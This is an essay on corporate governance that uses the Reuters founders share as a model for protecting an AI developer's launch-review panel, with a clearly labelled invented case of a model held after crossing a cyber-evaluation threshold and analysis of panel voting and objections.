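The news agency Reuters gave its guardians more power. In 1941, facing wartime threats of censorship and propaganda, its owners agreed on principles to keep the agency unbiased and free from control by any single interest. When Reuters sold shares to the public in 1984, its owners set up a separate company to hold one special share. This history comes from that separate company, now called Thomson Reuters Founders Share Company (2018), so it may leave out some awkward episodes.

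The directors of that company, known as trustees, could limit any investor to 15% of Reuters and veto certain changes to its constitution. An investor who went over the limit would have lost the votes attached to that holding until Reuters' board sold the excess. The trustees could therefore act before a takeover instead of suing after one. They say they fought off several attacks on Reuters' independence by refusing to relax the limit.

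Reuters' principles said that it must never pass into the hands of one interest, but in 2007 the trustees made an exception. Thomson, a Canadian information company, proposed to buy Reuters, which would give the Thomson family's investment company, Woodbridge, a majority of the combined business. The trustees could have refused, but they agreed because they trusted the family's promises and thought the deal would secure Reuters' finances.

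In return, Woodbridge promised the trustees that it would use its votes to support the principles. It also promised not to sell its shares, without the trustees' agreement, to anyone who had not made the same promise. Woodbridge is exempt from the 15% limit only while the Thomson family controls it. If its stake falls to 35% or below, the trustees regain their earlier rights.

The trustees negotiated again in 2018, when Thomson Reuters sold 55% of its financial data business, which was an important customer for Reuters news. They supported the sale and won a right of consent over any sale of the news agency and other material deals involving it. Thomson Reuters also agreed to keep Reuters as a separate business unit.

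The data business signed a 30-year contract to buy news from Reuters for at least $325 million a year, or almost $10 billion in total. The parties can't amend the contract to reduce the annual fee without the trustees' consent. The London Stock Exchange Group took on the contract when it bought the data business in 2021, so the funding continued under the new owner.

The trustees have less power over daily decisions. They have a right to consult the parent's board before it appoints or removes the editor-in-chief, but they cannot veto its choice. The parent's directors must pay "due regard" to the principles only as far as their other duties allow. The trustees also could not review individual stories, because Reuters publishes about 2 million a year, and the trustees number at most 18 and only have to meet twice a year.

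The Thomson Reuters trustees have kept their position partly because the company does not choose them. The committee that nominates new trustees includes two Thomson Reuters representatives, along with existing trustees, two judges from the European Court of Human Rights and representatives of press associations. Thomson Reuters (2024) still told investors in a filing that the founders share carried "extraordinary voting power". Thomson Reuters (2026) announced in January that the trustees' board had chosen Stephen Toope as its new chairman.

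An AI developer could use a similar share to protect a launch panel. The panel would meet within days and decide on individual models, while the shareholder would act only if the parent tried to dismiss the panel, weaken its rules or move the models out of its reach. This protection is limited because the shareholder can decide that an exception is worth making, as in the Thomson deal, especially if the company needs money.

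### An invented case: six weeks before launch

The companies, people and figures in this case are invented. Larch is an AI laboratory owned by Calder, a software company. Six weeks before a planned launch, Larch's new model completes 29 of 50 simulated cyber attacks, above the threshold of 25.

Larch has a five-member launch panel. Three members work for the group, as Calder's chief risk officer, Larch's head of research and Larch's general counsel. The other two are a university security researcher and a retired aviation regulator. Three votes can hold the release for 14 days, and only Calder's board can override the hold, in writing.

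The 14-day hold must start on the planned launch date. If it started on the day of the vote, it would expire about four weeks before the launch and would not delay it.

The table shows the same model reviewed first under these rules and then by a panel that can only give advice. The members vote the same way both times.

| Day | Panel with the power to hold | Advisory panel |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The evaluators tell the panel and the chair of Calder's risk committee that the model has crossed the threshold | The evaluators tell the head of Larch, who asks the panel for advice |
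| 3 | The panel votes 3–2 for a hold; the launch moves from day 42 to day 56 | The panel votes 3–2 to recommend a 14-day delay; the launch date stays the same |
| 5 | Calder's chief executive asks the board to override the hold | The head of Larch thanks the panel and keeps the date, promising extra monitoring |
| 10 | The directors read both sides' reasons and decline to sign an override | Calder's directors have not heard of the dispute |
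| 42 | Testers can still get past one of the safeguards; nobody releases the model | Testers can still get past one of the safeguards; Larch releases the model |
| 51 | Engineers fix the safeguard and the testers fail to break it | Engineers fix the safeguard, nine days after launch |
| 56 | The panel approves the model and Larch releases it | Calder's directors learn of the vote at their next quarterly meeting |

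The advisory panel had some value because it warned the head of Larch, who might have listened. But its outside members had to persuade someone who wanted the launch. Once the panel could hold a launch, the chief executive instead had to persuade directors to sign their names to a release that the reviewers considered unsafe.

The directors could have signed if they thought the risk too small to justify the delay, which Calder expects to cost $10 million a day, or $140 million in all. The model would then have gone on sale on day 42 under either set of rules, but the directors would have left a written record of their reasons, which an auditor or an attorney general could read later.

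The hold could also have been a mistake. If the engineers had fixed the safeguard by day 40, the panel should have lifted the hold early and let Larch launch on time. A panel that refused to look at new evidence until the 14 days were over would deserve much of the criticism it got.

#### How likely is the third vote?

The two outside members cannot hold a model by themselves. Suppose both want a hold, and each of the three insiders joins them with probability *r*, independently of the others. The chance of at least one joining is

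1 − (1 − *r*)³.

If *r* is 20%, the panel holds the model 49% of the time. If protecting the risk officer's job raises that person's probability to 60% and the other two stay at 20%, the chance of a hold becomes 1 − (0.4 × 0.8 × 0.8), or about 74%.

An outside member's absence matters even more. If one misses the meeting and each of the three insiders is again only 20% likely to vote to stop the launch, at least two insiders have to join the remaining outsider. The chance of that is 3*r*²(1 − *r*) + *r*³, or about 10%. A product chief could get a launch through by scheduling the meeting when an outsider can't attend, so each outside member should have a substitute.

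Insiders who share a boss may not vote independently. If all three insiders always vote the same way, the chance of a hold when both outsiders want one falls from 49% to 20%. Choosing insiders who report to different people would help.

### Would a hold hand the market to rivals?

A hold costs money, and some customers who go to a rival will not come back. But 14 days is about 13% of the 110 days between major releases, and the hold applies only when something triggers it. A developer that expects to cross a threshold can also start its safety case earlier.

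Schuett argues that a rushed launch can be expensive too. In February 2023, Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value, as its share price fell 9%, after Google's chatbot Bard made a mistake in a public demonstration. That is more than 700 times the cost of the delay in the invented case. The example is slightly awkward, though, because investors may have been worried mostly that Google was falling behind OpenAI, which is an argument for launching faster.

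The objection is more serious if the panel keeps renewing the hold. A developer could lose most of a model's useful life while a rival with weaker safeguards sells a model with the same abilities. After a second renewal, Calder's board should have to vote on whether to continue the hold. The board could then consider the competition openly, and the panel could not block a product indefinitely by never reaching a decision.

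A panel cannot stop the race between developers. The reviewers should acknowledge when a rival's release has made a hold less useful, but they should also ask whether the rival's model has the same abilities, since the product team will nearly always say it does.

### Outside members have interests of their own

DeepMind's experience with Musk and Hoffman shows why this objection matters. Besides asking outside members to sign a non-compete agreement, a developer can ask them to declare their investments and sell any shares in AI companies. It can also show them only what they need to judge the model under review.

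A member with a conflict of interest should not vote, and the substitute should vote instead. Otherwise, if a hold still needs three votes, an abstention has the same effect as a vote for the launch, and the company could disable its own panel by finding a conflict when it wants to avoid a hold.

Insiders have interests too. Most own shares in the parent company or hope for promotion, and few people think this disqualifies them. In the hypothetical case, the two outsiders cannot stop a launch unless at least one insider agrees, so a single outsider with a grudge could do little harm.

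Outside members can also resign in public. Nine of the 11 members of Axon's ethics board did so in 2022, after the company announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting them first. Axon then paused the project. The resignations worked better than the members' advice had, but they left the board without most of its members. If a panel has the power to hold a launch, its members don't need to resign to have an effect.

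### The parent can always reorganise

This objection is the hardest to answer because it is mostly true. No internal rule can fully protect a review panel from the company's owners, and Google's reorganisations have already ended DeepMind's health panel and moved its responsibility team.

The rules can at least cover any release of a model by any part of the group, so that they still apply if the laboratory moves to another division. Requiring a year's notice before the company can weaken the rules would stop it from using a reorganisation to allow a launch that the panel had just held. A special share held by an outsider would go further, since the parent would need the holder's consent to dissolve the panel or move the model.

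A parent could still break its agreements if it decided that a model worth tens of billions of dollars justified years of litigation, much as Unilever and Magnum spent years in court over an ice cream brand. That would be harder if the contract let an arbitrator stop the release within days, and if a trust already held enough money to pay the panel's lawyers.

Few parent companies would accept all of this for a laboratory they already control. When DeepMind asked for far less than a permanent outside veto over Google's products, Google had no urgent reason to agree and refused. A parent is more likely to accept a narrow version, with short holds, a few specific triggers and a board that can overrule the panel. It might do so to satisfy a regulator, to keep researchers who are threatening to leave, or because its directors want to hear about a dangerous model before the press reports on it.
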